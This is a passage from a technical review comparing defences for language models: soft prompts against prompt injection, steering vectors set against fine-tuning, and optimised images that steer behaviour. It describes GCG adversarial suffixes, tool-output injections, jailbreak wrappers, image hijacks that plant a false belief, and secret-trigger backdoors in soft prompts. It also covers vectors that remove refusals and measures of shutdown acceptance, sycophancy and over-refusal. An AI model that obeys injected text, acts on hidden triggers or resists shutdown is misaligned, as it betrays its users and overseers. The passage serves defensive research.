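The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while the right answer becomes less likely, as long as the wrong answer's probability falls faster. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −20, and training lowers the right one to −40 and the wrong one to −100. With β = 0.1, the bracket times β is 0.1 × (−20 + 80) = 6, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.002. By this measure training has nearly finished, but the right answer is now about 500 million times less likely than before, and the supervised loss would have risen.

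Chen and colleagues trained the tokens with both losses on Llama 3.1, whose win rate without a defence is 29.1%.

| What training adjusts | Win rate, StruQ loss | Win rate, SecAlign loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 soft token | 28.4% | 18.7% |
| 5 soft tokens | 28.5% | 26.8% |
| 20 soft tokens | 29.0% | 19.6% |
| LoRA | 27.6% | 27.5% |

With the SecAlign loss, no attack in this test succeeded on any of the four. LoRA lost almost no usefulness, while one soft token lost about ten points. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few embeddings are not enough to learn the harder objective. That can't be the full explanation, since 20 tokens did much worse than five. The learning rate may have been wrong for this loss, as their learning-rate tests used the StruQ loss. The training data may also have contributed. Every training input in the SecAlign recipe contains an injection, according to Chen, Peng and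 colleagues' description of its later version, Meta-SecAlign. Unlike StruQ, the recipe therefore has no clean examples to help preserve the model's ordinary answers.

LoRA can also make a model less useful. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, trained a LoRA with SecAlign's objective on a different dataset and model. The trained model answered an extra trivia question from the user only 14.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% before training. The injected instructions in that dataset are trivia questions, so the model learned to avoid trivia answers even when the user asked for them.

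Chen, Peng and colleagues identify another weakness. The term p₀ keeps the trained model near the undefended one on injected inputs, where the undefended model misbehaves. They instead compute p₀ on the same input with the injection removed. This keeps the direction of each example's gradient the same but gives more weight to examples where the injection had most swayed the undefended model. Because the method changes the loss and not the set of trained values, it could also be used to train soft tokens.

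### The comparison, model by model

On TaskTracker, the largest benchmark, with over 31,000 cases, hand-written injections succeeded an average of 0.24% of the time against the soft tokens, compared with 0.20% to 0.51% against the fine-tuned defences. These rates are too close to zero to rank the methods. The methods differ more on SEP, and their order on Falcon3 is unexpected. Attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against the soft tokens, 11.6% against StruQ with LoRA and 35.4% against SecAlign. StruQ with full fine-tuning had the lowest rate, 2.0%, but its win rate on the same benchmark fell from 50.5% to 31.3%, while the win rate with soft tokens was 48.3%.

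The soft tokens also preserved general usefulness. Their average win rate on AlpacaFarm was 29.7%, practically the same as with no defence, while the fine-tuned versions averaged between 28.1% and 29.6%.

To test a stronger attacker, Chen and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG appends tokens to the injection and repeatedly changes them, using the model's gradients to find substitutions that make "Hacked" a more likely reply. The attacker computed these gradients with the soft tokens in place. The table gives attack success for this test and for InjecAgent, a benchmark of about 1,000 cases in which the model calls software tools and the injection arrives in a tool's output.

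| Test | Model | No defence | Soft tokens | StruQ, LoRA | StruQ, full | SecAlign, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| GCG | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 10.1% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| GCG | Falcon3 7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| GCG | Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 65.4% | 46.2% | 64.9% |
| Tool use | Llama 3 8B | 29.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
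| Tool use | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.0% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Tool use | Falcon3 7B | 20.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Tool use | Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5% | 15.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.5% |

Against GCG, fine-tuning protects the Llama models clearly better than soft tokens do. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded about eight times as often against the soft tokens as against a LoRA trained with the same loss and data. On Falcon3, the soft tokens beat both LoRA versions and lost only to full fine-tuning, which also reduced usefulness the most. On Qwen2.5, the soft tokens came last, although no defence kept the attack success rate below 46%. The soft tokens' average rate of 48.8% is therefore not representative of any of the four models.

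SecAlign was the strongest defence against GCG on the Llama models. The soft tokens in this comparison were trained with StruQ's loss, so part of the gap between them and SecAlign may come from the loss. Five tokens trained with SecAlign's loss had a win rate only 1.7 points lower than those trained with StruQ's, so they would be worth testing against GCG. Chen and colleagues didn't report that test.

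In the tool-use test, the soft tokens were roughly as good as fine-tuning on three models, and on Llama 3.1 they beat both StruQ versions. On Qwen2.5, however, 15.8% of attacks succeeded against the soft tokens, compared with 0.5% to 5.5% against the fine-tuned versions. Even repeating the user's task after the data, known as the sandwich defence, worked better there, reducing attack success to 11.7%. InjecAgent's prompts are very long, and long inputs diluting the prefix could be part of the reason, but the other three models handled the same prompts well.

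Absolute rates on InjecAgent also depend heavily on how tool outputs are formatted. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 16% attack success on an undefended Llama model when tool outputs arrived in the model's own tool-message format. The rate was 46% in the text layout that the SecAlign developers use, and adding a sandwich reminder lowered it to 10%. Since all the defences in the table were tested with the same layout, their ranking is more reliable than the percentages. A developer whose software passes tool outputs differently should still repeat the test.

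### Later tests

Penman tested the published soft tokens for Llama 3.1 8B alongside Meta-SecAlign. The comparison is not matched, because Meta-SecAlign has its own training recipe. But Penman uses both as baselines for a competing defence, so it has no obvious reason to favour either.

The soft tokens again stopped many attacks. On TensorTrust, a set of attacks that people wrote to get past an access code, they cut the attack success rate from 68.9% to 36.5%, compared with 43.2% for Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign did better on attacks hidden in retrieved passages. In one set of these, the soft tokens cut the success rate from 95.0% to 17.5%, while Meta-SecAlign cut it to 0.5%.

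Penman found a much larger loss of usefulness than the original study did. Penman's version of SEP added a second question to the trusted instruction and counted how often the model answered it. The undefended model did so 91.3% of the time, Meta-SecAlign 78.7% and the model with soft tokens 55.3%. Chen and colleagues had found a fall of only 0.9 points on SEP, but they used a judge to compare the model's overall answers with another model's. A model that does its main task but skips an extra request could plausibly score well on their measure and badly on Penman's.

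Penman also had a judge compare each defended model's answers with those of the same model undefended, on AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions. A score of 50% would mean no difference. The soft tokens scored 39.6% and the fine-tuned model, Meta-SecAlign, scored 31.6%, so both defences made answers noticeably worse, and fine-tuning did so more. The original win rates may have hidden some of this decline because they were measured against GPT-4 Turbo, which beats most of the answers with or without a defence.

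LoRAs can also make a model skip requests, as soft tokens do. Penman trained three LoRAs on Qwen3.5 9B to resist injections, and the share of extra questions answered fell from 92.5% to between 64% and 80%. Like soft tokens, the LoRAs act on the entire prompt. With the model's weights frozen, trained vectors added only at the positions of the untrusted text kept the share at 92.9%.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reused the method for a different task. Llama 3.1 8B had to summarise several people's opinions on a policy into a consensus statement, and one of the opinions contained an injection. Gudiño-Rosero measured how often the injection changed the statement's position (agreement, disagreement or ambiguity). This happened 57.9% of the time without a defence and 46% to 47% of the time with 20 soft tokens. SecAlign's newer recipe did about the same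 as the soft tokens.

Both defences were weak, and they performed roughly equally. Gudiño-Rosero placed the soft tokens on a model that preference training had already adapted to the task, so some of the improvement may have come from that training. Combining a filter for injected text, structured summaries of each opinion and reinforcement learning on how to count the majority did much better, at 20.2%.

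Fine-tuned defences have improved. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3.6 27B against PISmith, an attack that trains a separate model to write injections for each defence. PISmith succeeded on 94.0% of inputs, against 97.9% with no defence. Their own method reduced this to 9.0%. In their method, the model answers an injected input, and the original model scores each token of that answer using the same input without the injection. When an answer serves both the user and the attacker, the model therefore gets feedback on each token, whereas a preference label covers the answer as a whole.

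Chen, Peng and colleagues used their revised loss to train on attacks strengthened by a search procedure, which kept the best of 240 attempts for each example. Three adaptive attacks then succeeded at most 13.3% of the time on the same Qwen model. There is no such figure for the original five tokens, and the models and attacks are too different for a direct comparison with the GCG results. But the finding that soft tokens are comparable to fine-tuning was based on the fine-tuned defences of 2025, which have since performed badly against stronger attacks. Both new training methods use the undefended model's behaviour on clean inputs as the target, as soft-token training does, so researchers could also try them with a frozen model.

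### Soft prompts against jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues exclude jailbreaks and users' attempts to extract data from the scope of their defence. For jailbreaks, they point to prompt tuning by Zheng, Yin and colleagues in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), and to other work that searches for protective prompts made of real words. Their own results don't measure how well a soft prompt would work against these attacks.

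Part of the procedure could carry over to jailbreaks. For an injection attack, the training target is the model's answer to the input with the injection removed. A jailbreak often wraps a harmful request in a story or a false pretext. An aligned model usually refuses the same request without the wrapping, and that refusal could be the target. The soft prompt would then extend an existing refusal to disguised requests. If the model complies even without the wrapping, its answer is the wrong target, and the developer has to write the refusals or get them from another model.

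For prompt injection, ordinary tasks are enough for the clean half of the data to train the tokens not to disrupt the model's normal behaviour. For jailbreaks, the clean half would also need harmless stories and harmless questions about dangerous subjects. Otherwise, the tokens could reduce attack success simply by making the model refuse more often.

### Whether anyone can read the trained vectors

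A developer can inspect a written safety prompt by reading it. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that interpreting a soft prompt by finding the word whose embedding is closest to each vector can mislead. They found that soft prompts lie in regions of the embedding space separate from those that contain natural language.

The safety tokens for Llama 3.1 are an extreme case. Chen and colleagues added up the absolute values of the 4,096 numbers in each vector. The sum averaged 34 for words in the vocabulary, with a maximum of 47. For the soft tokens it averaged 4,332, about 127 times as much. Measured the same way, a soft token of average size must be between 4,285 and 4,379 away from any word. All words are therefore about equally far from it, so we can learn almost nothing about what the token does from the nearest one.

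Roughly three quarters of this size was there before training, since 4,096 random numbers from the same normal distribution have absolute values with an expected sum of about 3,270. The large values therefore don't show that the tokens had to learn something extreme. Comparing only the directions of the vectors is unlikely to help much, because those were also random at the start.

Bailey and colleagues warn that soft prompts nobody can interpret could let someone manipulate a deployed model. A supplier could train tokens that block injections in every published test but also make the model obey a secret phrase, and reading the vectors would not reveal this. A LoRA adapter or a fully fine-tuned model could hide the same behaviour. In this respect soft prompts are worse than written prompts but no worse than fine-tuning, and a developer who gets a soft prompt or a fine-tuned model from an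 outside supplier has to rely on testing.

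## Using a steering vector in place of a weight change

A soft prompt can influence the text after it only through attention. A steering vector is added directly to the activations, which makes it more like a weight change, and in some tests it works almost as well as one. The main difference from a weight change is that the vector is the same for every input.

### Computing the vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate the usual method with a vector for code safety. A developer runs a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones through the model and records the activations at one layer. If μ₊ is the average activation for the safe prompts and μ₋ the average for the malicious ones, the steering vector is:

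v = μ₊ − μ₋

Anything the two sets share, such as being about code, largely cancels out. For each new prompt, the software adds αv to the activation h at that layer.

In their own experiments, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a model write 500 responses that displayed a trait such as joy or sycophancy, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response. For contrast, they used either 500 responses with the opposite trait or 500 texts generated from an empty prompt.

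The developer still has to choose the layer, the token positions and the strength α. The layer is usually a middle one. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) picks the layer where the squared distance between the two averages is largest relative to the spread within each set. Some researchers steer only the last token of the prompt, some steer the whole prompt, and many also steer every token the model generates.

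A developer can also train v by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages, keeping the weights frozen and adjusting v to make the wanted responses more probable. This works much better on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can work a given concept into a model's answers. AxBench rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. It then combines the ratings in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on Gemma 2 9B of 0.322 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.788 for trained ones.

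### What too much strength does

Raising a steering vector's strength can ruin the text before the target behaviour stops increasing. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), doubling the strength of a difference-of-means vector on a small Pythia model raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered the combined score for fluency and following the instruction from 1.01 to 0.25. At ten times that strength, the combined score was 0.04, but the concept score was higher still because the judge recognised related words in incoherent text. A developer who measured only the target behaviour would therefore have chosen one of the worst settings.

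The damage can also be harder to notice. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a strongly steered answer that avoided the past tense and passed an automatic check even though the steering had distorted its meaning. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, from 64.1% to 46.3% on an 8B Llama model and from 85.5% to 73.4% on a 70B one. The paper tested feature steering, which pushes activations along directions found by an unsupervised analysis of the model. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt did not lower accuracy on either model.

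Steering at high strength makes a model incoherent because transformers normalise activations, rescaling them to a standard size, before using them. When α is very large, αv is much larger than h, so the normalised activation retains little except the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the scores for the next token converge to values that depend only on v, so the model responds to every prompt in the same way. When they set α to 200 with a vector for joy, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

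Small steering strengths do much less harm. In a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the loss on ordinary text rises roughly with the square of the strength when the strength is near zero, so halving a small strength cuts the damage to about a quarter. They found the same U-shaped curve in real language models. They suggest finding the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt, then choosing a lower strength that produces as much of the desired behaviour as possible within a fixed limit on lost quality. But their theory implies that the best strength varies with the prompt, so a value tuned on one kind of input may be too weak or too strong for another.

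High steering strengths work better for some behaviours than for others. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), vectors changed which software tool a model chose. Eight instruction-tuned models with at least four billion parameters reached high accuracy at strengths between 0.5 and 1, and maintained it at the highest strengths tested. But choosing a tool takes only a few tokens, so there is less text for the steering to degrade.

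### Steering four tokens of the prompt

The damage also grows with the number of tokens steered. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered a random share of tokens to make Gemma 2 2B less toxic, and found that repetition increased steadily with that share. Bao and colleagues steer far fewer tokens with the Prompt-Only Steering Vector (PrOSV). They add the vector to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and to none of the generated tokens. This changes the keys and values that the model stores for those four positions, which later tokens attend to.

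They also train the strength along with the direction, which avoids searching for a good value for each new vector. Because the two are multiplied, a large step in either one can destabilise training. Their analysis suggests that the learning rate for the strength should grow with the square root of the activation's length, and the rate for the direction should shrink by the same factor. When earlier researchers fixed the strength at 1, their trained vectors scored only 0.024 on Gemma 2 9B.

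To measure side effects, Bao and colleagues left the steering on while the models solved school arithmetic problems. A model might work out the price of some apples while a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge is active. The table gives results for vectors trained with a preference objective.

| Method | AxBench score, Gemma 2 9B | Arithmetic, Gemma 2 9B | AxBench score, Qwen2.5 32B | Arithmetic, Qwen2.5 32B |
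|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 93.0% | – | 97.0% |
| Written prompt | 1.075 | 88.6% | 1.060 | 93.4% |
| Vector on every token | 0.886 | 4.2% | 0.982 | 6.9% |
| PrOSV | 0.905 | 66.8% | 1.102 | 79.2% |

PrOSV steers slightly better than a vector applied to every token and preserves far more arithmetic accuracy. It still lowers accuracy by 18 to 26 points, whereas a written prompt lowers it by about four. Mentioning a bridge therefore interferes little with arithmetic, and most of PrOSV's loss comes from the way it steers.

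Like a prefix, PrOSV works through the keys and values of a few positions, so long inputs might dilute its effect. On the arithmetic prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, PrOSV's steering score on Gemma 2 9B was 0.58, compared with 0.75 for a vector applied to every token. On Qwen2.5 32B, PrOSV scored higher than the every-token vector, 1.08 to 0.90, so the larger model seems less affected by dilution.

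These results show that PrOSV improves on other steering vectors, but Bao and colleagues did not compare it with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Working a concept into an answer is also a much simpler behaviour than refusing appropriately.

### Why one vector can imitate a weight change, and when it cannot

Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from W to W + ΔW. For an input x, the output changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. Adding a steering vector v to the original output instead gives Wx + v. Since v is the same for every input, the two results match only for inputs where ΔWx = v.

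A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let ΔW add half of the input's first coordinate to the first coordinate of the output:

ΔW(x₁, x₂) = (x₁/2, 0)

A developer has only inputs like (2, 1), for which the change is (1, 0), and so sets v = (1, 0).

| Input | Change from ΔW | Change from v | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |

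On the second input, the vector points in the wrong direction. Without steering, the distance from the fine-tuned result would be only 1. If a share p of the inputs is of the second kind, the mean squared error is 4p with the vector and 1 without it, so steering increases the error once p exceeds a quarter. Refitting the vector on an even mixture doesn't help, because the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is zero, which is the same as no steering.

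For instance, the first coordinate might represent how harmful a request is, with ΔW pushing the model towards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A vector fitted only on harmful requests would then make the model more likely to refuse harmless ones too. Steering can fail in this way under distribution shift when the vector is correct on the original inputs but new inputs differ in the coordinate that determines the right change.

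The example treats the fine-tuned model as correct, but fine-tuning can also generalise wrongly. If the training data contain only inputs like (2, 1), they give no evidence that the change should reverse at (−2, 1). If the right behaviour were to add (1, 0) for every input, the fixed vector would generalise better than ΔW.

A vector can also match a weight change exactly. If ΔW instead added the second coordinate to the first, both inputs would receive (1, 0), because their second coordinate is 1. Some real fine-tuning works much like this. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that act on the implications of facts scattered through their fine-tuning data. In many cases, LoRA had essentially learned to add a constant vector that pushed the model towards a general concept. Steering vectors trained from scratch produced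 the same generalisation.

This was true even for a backdoor, a behaviour that should appear only when a trigger is present. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that adding a vector whether or not the trigger was present was enough. This is probably because the layers after the vector are nonlinear, so the same vector can have different effects depending on the rest of the activation. But the frozen layers determine how its effect varies, and training the vector cannot change those layers.

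### How close steering comes to fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues work out how steering relates to fine-tuning for a feed-forward step, assuming that both make small changes. For a single matrix, steering the input gives W(h + Δh) = Wh + WΔh, while fine-tuning gives (W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh. Steering matches fine-tuning if WΔh = ΔWh, which generally requires a different Δh for each h.

In current models, the feed-forward step has two matrices that take the activation as input and a third that produces the output. Steering before the step can imitate changes to the first two. Changing the third adds a separate term to the output, which steering can supply only after the step. Adila and colleagues therefore steer at the end of each layer, where a shift can also account for changes in attention. The feed-forward output makes up only about 40% to 70% of the size of a layer's output.

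The earlier result, within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, came from shifts that depend on the input. Adila and colleagues also trained a version with one fixed vector per layer. Across four models, its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. The gap varied widely by task. On Llama 3.1 8B, fixed vectors matched full fine-tuning at working out what a pronoun refers to, but were 4.3 points worse at arithmetic. On Qwen3 4B, they were 11.8 points worse at evaluating long nested lists of operations.

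The input-dependent version also did well in two other kinds of training. After instruction tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 11.3%, compared with 11.5% for full fine-tuning and 10.5% for LoRA. These differences are about as large as the measurement uncertainty. With reinforcement learning on arithmetic, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.2% to 84.7%, while LoRA raised it to 81.5%.

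Most of these tests measure accuracy on the kind of task used in training. Adila and colleagues say they did not comprehensively study side effects such as distribution shift, and that their theory may fail when changes are large. Their results therefore show that steering can learn what fine-tuning learns, but not that it still matches fine-tuning when conditions change.

Fixed vectors can do better still when the model already has the skill. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train vectors on mathematics, and the results came close to full fine-tuning for nearly all the models and datasets. In one case, vectors trained on school arithmetic and tested on harder problems did better than full fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. Where the vectors fell short, LoRA usually closed the gap. These results fit the view that steering mostly selects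 skills the model has from pretraining, as prefixes seem to do.

### Converting a LoRA into steering vectors

Kunda and colleagues start from a trained LoRA and calculate the vector that best approximates it. They multiply the LoRA by a strength s, where 0 is the original model and 1 the fine-tuned one. At a given layer, the activation for input x is then:

h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + s·d(x) + r

Here d(x) is the rate at which the activation changes as s increases from 0, and r is the error from treating the change as linear in s. This error is at most s²/2 times a bound on the activation's second derivatives with respect to s, so it is small if the LoRA's effect grows at a nearly constant rate as its strength increases.

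The shift d(x) still depends on the input, so Kunda and colleagues average it over a set of inputs to get one vector v. They prove that the mean squared difference between d(x) and v is at most:

L²Q²/2

L is the largest distance between any two inputs in the set, and Q is the upper limit on how quickly the shift changes from one input to another. In the two-dimensional example with both inputs, L is 4 and Q is 0.5, so the bound is 16 × 0.25 / 2 = 2. The true value is 1, since the average vector is zero and each shift has length 1.

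This bound covers only the inputs used to compute the average. If those inputs are all (2, 1), L is zero and so is the bound, but the vector is still wrong by 2 at (−2, 1). A small bound therefore doesn't guarantee a small error under distribution shift unless the developer's inputs already include the kinds that will appear in use.

Kunda and colleagues trained LoRAs for three styles, which were answering through an elaborate analogy, using bullet points and writing in archaic language. They tested the styles alone and in combination, and used a classifier to check whether each requested style was present. They also trained correction terms for combining the LoRAs, partly to keep the approximation error small. The table gives the average share of answers that had a requested style.

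| Model | Vector at one layer | Vectors at all layers | The LoRAs themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the single-layer vectors reached 46.4%, compared with 27.4% for difference-of-means vectors, 30.3% for the best competing method and 79.9% for the LoRAs. The LoRAs do better partly because they act at every layer, so the all-layer vectors are a fairer comparison. Those vectors come within about 11 points of the LoRAs on Qwen but fall 34 points short on Gemma and 44 on Mistral.

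Analogies account for much of the gap. On Mistral, the LoRAs used an analogy in 76.0% of the answers that should have had one, compared with 0.3% for vectors at all layers. For bullet points, the figures were 93.8% and 64.7%. This may be because an analogy has to suit the question, so the necessary shift varies more between inputs than the shift for bullet points. Kunda and colleagues didn't test this directly. The test prompts were ordinary user requests, so most of the gap probably exists even without a deliberate change in conditions.

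### Steered activations that no text prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation differs from every activation that a text prompt can produce, with probability 1 over the random choice of the model's initial weights.

A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite number of activations at any layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions, so adding a steering vector to one of them would almost certainly give an activation that no prompt can produce.

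The proof makes this precise for vectors computed from the model itself. Let θ be the model's parameters. For a steered prompt and a candidate prompt, define:

g(θ) = |steered activation − candidate's activation|²

The two activations match only where g(θ) = 0. If the network's functions are smooth enough to equal their Taylor series around every point, so is g. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. The sine function, for example, is zero only at multiples of π, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of being exactly one of them. For each pair of prompts, Mishra and colleagues construct one setting of the parameters where g is not zero, which shows that g is not zero everywhere. The activations for each pair therefore match with probability zero, and the probability that a match occurs for any of a finite number of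 pairs is also zero.

The same argument covers a vector designed to force a match at one token. The activations almost surely differ again at the next token.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The feed-forward steps use smooth functions such as GELU.
- Training starts from random parameters drawn from a continuous distribution and takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- Each contrasting set has at least two prompts, which do not all have the same length or share a token at any position.
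- The arithmetic is exact, without rounding.

Mishra and colleagues consider the assumption about contrasting sets true of all sets used in practice. Taken literally, it fails for many chat models, because the software starts every prompt with the same marker. This probably doesn't invalidate the result, since the marker is in both sets and its contribution should largely cancel in the subtraction.

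They tested the claim on three models with about one billion parameters or fewer, using one vector that removes refusals and another that gives the model an evil persona. For each vector, they took ten prompts and tried to recover a prompt from its activations one token at a time, testing every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the match. This recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token in every case. When they instead chose the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced ordinary, unsteered answers.

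The recovery method is limited to prompts of the original length, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer ones, with up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered activations than they were with no examples.

### What the theorem leaves open

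That experiment shows why the theorem doesn't rule out matching behaviour. Two different activations can give the highest score to the same next word, so a prompt may produce the same answers as a steering vector even when the activations differ. The answers matter more than the activations to a developer deciding whether steering can replace fine-tuning. Still, success with a steering vector is weak evidence that a written prompt could do the same.

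The theorem rules out only exact matches. A prompt could in principle produce activations very close to the steered ones, and the model would then probably generate nearly the same text. The experiments found no close matches, but they covered only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Rounding could also create exact matches, because computers store numbers with limited precision and two different activations could round to the same stored values. Mishra and colleagues found no matches on a Llama model with weights rounded to four bits, but their proof does not cover rounding.

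Mishra and colleagues say their claim does not extend to soft prompts, which fall outside the theorem because they vary continuously. A rough count still suggests that soft prompts could rarely reproduce steered activations exactly. On a model the size of Llama 3 8B, five soft tokens have 20,480 adjustable numbers, while the activation of each later token has 4,096 at each layer. Five soft tokens therefore have enough adjustable numbers to set the activations of five later tokens at one layer, but steering usually shifts every token in a long text. In a small preliminary test, Mishra and colleagues trained prefixes of 1 to 15 soft tokens and could not reproduce the steered answers.

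An image offers far more freedom. By the same count, the 338,688 pixel values of a LLaVA-1.5 image would be enough for about 82 tokens, although each pixel's limited range and the fixed encoder reduce what they can achieve. Images are usually stored with only 256 levels per pixel value, so there are finitely many, and an exact match may be as improbable as it is for text. But the VISOR images described earlier only need to bring the activations close to the steered ones, which the theorem allows.

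## Optimising an image to carry a behaviour

VISOR is meant for people who can't add a steering vector to a model's activations but can attach an image to a request. Phute and Balakrishnan compute the vector and optimise the image on their own copy of the model. After that, they only have to send the image with each prompt.

### Copying a steering vector into pixels

Suppose a developer wants a model to agree less often with users who are wrong. Contrasting agreeing answers with correcting ones gives a vector v for each chosen layer, pointing towards correction. The developer runs several prompts with a plain grey image x₀, records the activations and adds the vector to them to get targets. Gradient descent then looks for the image x that minimises:

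Σ over prompts p and layers ℓ of |h_ℓ(x, p) − (h_ℓ(x₀, p) + αv_ℓ)|²

Here h_ℓ(x, p) is the activation at layer ℓ, at or just before the point where agreeing and correcting answers diverge, and α is the steering strength.

In a simple example with one layer, two-dimensional activations and two prompts, the grey image produces activations of (2, 1) and (0, 3). If αv is (−1, 0), the targets are (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the grey image's error is 1 + 1 = 2. An image that produces (1.2, 1) and (−0.5, 3) has an error of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. It moves both activations in the right direction, but by 0.8 and 0.5 instead of the full 1.

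The target shift is the same for every prompt, so the image copies the vector's main weakness along with its effect. The copy is also imperfect because an image, like a prefix, can influence later text only through attention.

An earlier method matched the model's outputs instead of its activations. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) trained images to reproduce the effect of a written prompt stating that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. With the written prompt, all the answers to 20 test questions fitted the false claim. With an image whose pixels could take any value, 85% did. The share fell to 40% when each colour value could differ from that of an ordinary photograph by at most 32 out of 255, and to 10% when the limit was 16.

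The single-model images in *VISOR++* have no such limit. This is reasonable for an operator, who doesn't need to disguise the image, but the results don't show whether slight changes to a user's own photograph could steer the model in the same way.

### Results on two models

Phute and Balakrishnan tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and IDEFICS2-8B, which have different image encoders and language models. They used three sets of questions from earlier work on steering vectors. The refusal set has 128 test questions, the survival-instinct set, which covers commands such as shutting down, has 300, and the sycophancy set has only 50.

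Each question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The score is that answer's probability divided by the combined probability of both, averaged over the questions and multiplied by 100. The table also includes results from *VISOR++* for a single image optimised for both models.

| Goal | Model | No steering | System prompt | Vector | Image for one model | Image for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
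| More refusal | LLaVA-1.5 | 64.3 | 82.4 | 93.4 | 83.1 | 79.9 |
| More refusal | IDEFICS2 | 52.0 | 83.2 | 81.7 | 94.0 | 90.9 |
| More acceptance of shutdown | LLaVA-1.5 | 52.3 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 57.5 |
| More acceptance of shutdown | IDEFICS2 | 45.6 | 64.8 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| Less sycophancy | LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 39.4 | 39.3 | 62.3 |
| Less sycophancy | IDEFICS2 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 58.1 |

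The image's clearest advantage over a system prompt is on sycophancy. On LLaVA, the image lowers the sycophancy score by about 30 points, while the prompt lowers it by less than two. With 50 questions, the standard error of such a score could be as high as seven points, but a fall of 30 is too large to be chance. However, the prompt was weak, because it told the model to think for itself and be truthful but didn't mention disagreeing with users. On refusal, where the prompt directly told the model to refuse, the prompt did about as well as the image on LLaVA.

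The joint image works nearly as well as the single-model images for refusal. For sycophancy, it achieves only about a quarter of their reduction on LLaVA and half on IDEFICS2. *VISOR++* reports that this image had not fully converged after 20,000 steps, so longer training might help.

On IDEFICS2, the image strengthened refusal more than the vector it was optimised to reproduce. The objective constrains activations only at certain layers and positions, so the image may have other effects that also increase refusal. Nobody has tested this explanation. In other cases, such side effects could just as easily be unwanted.

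It is also unclear how useful the extra refusal is. Phute and Balakrishnan define high refusal as consistently rejecting any request, and their system prompt tells the model always to refuse. A model that scores 94 may therefore refuse harmless requests too. A lower sycophancy score also doesn't show whether the model still agrees with users who are right.

The optimised images barely changed MMLU accuracy, but the baseline also included an image, so the comparison doesn't measure any loss of accuracy from adding an image to a text-only question.

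The scores are weak evidence of what a model would write by itself. If the agreeing answer has a probability of 3% and the correcting one 1%, the score is 75, although the model would almost always write something else. Neither VISOR study scores free-form answers from the models it steers, or compares the image with LoRA, full fine-tuning or a soft prompt. The studies therefore show that an image can replace a steering vector on these questions, but not whether it can replace fine-tuned alignment.

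Other work suggests that images can steer longer answers. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) optimised images to act as soft prompts that set the tone, language or political slant of a model's answers about the picture. The images worked as well as written instructions, and sometimes better. For example, an image got LLaVA to answer in Spanish when it ignored a written request to do so. Tone and language are simpler than safety because they apply to every answer in the same way.

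### Moving the image to another model

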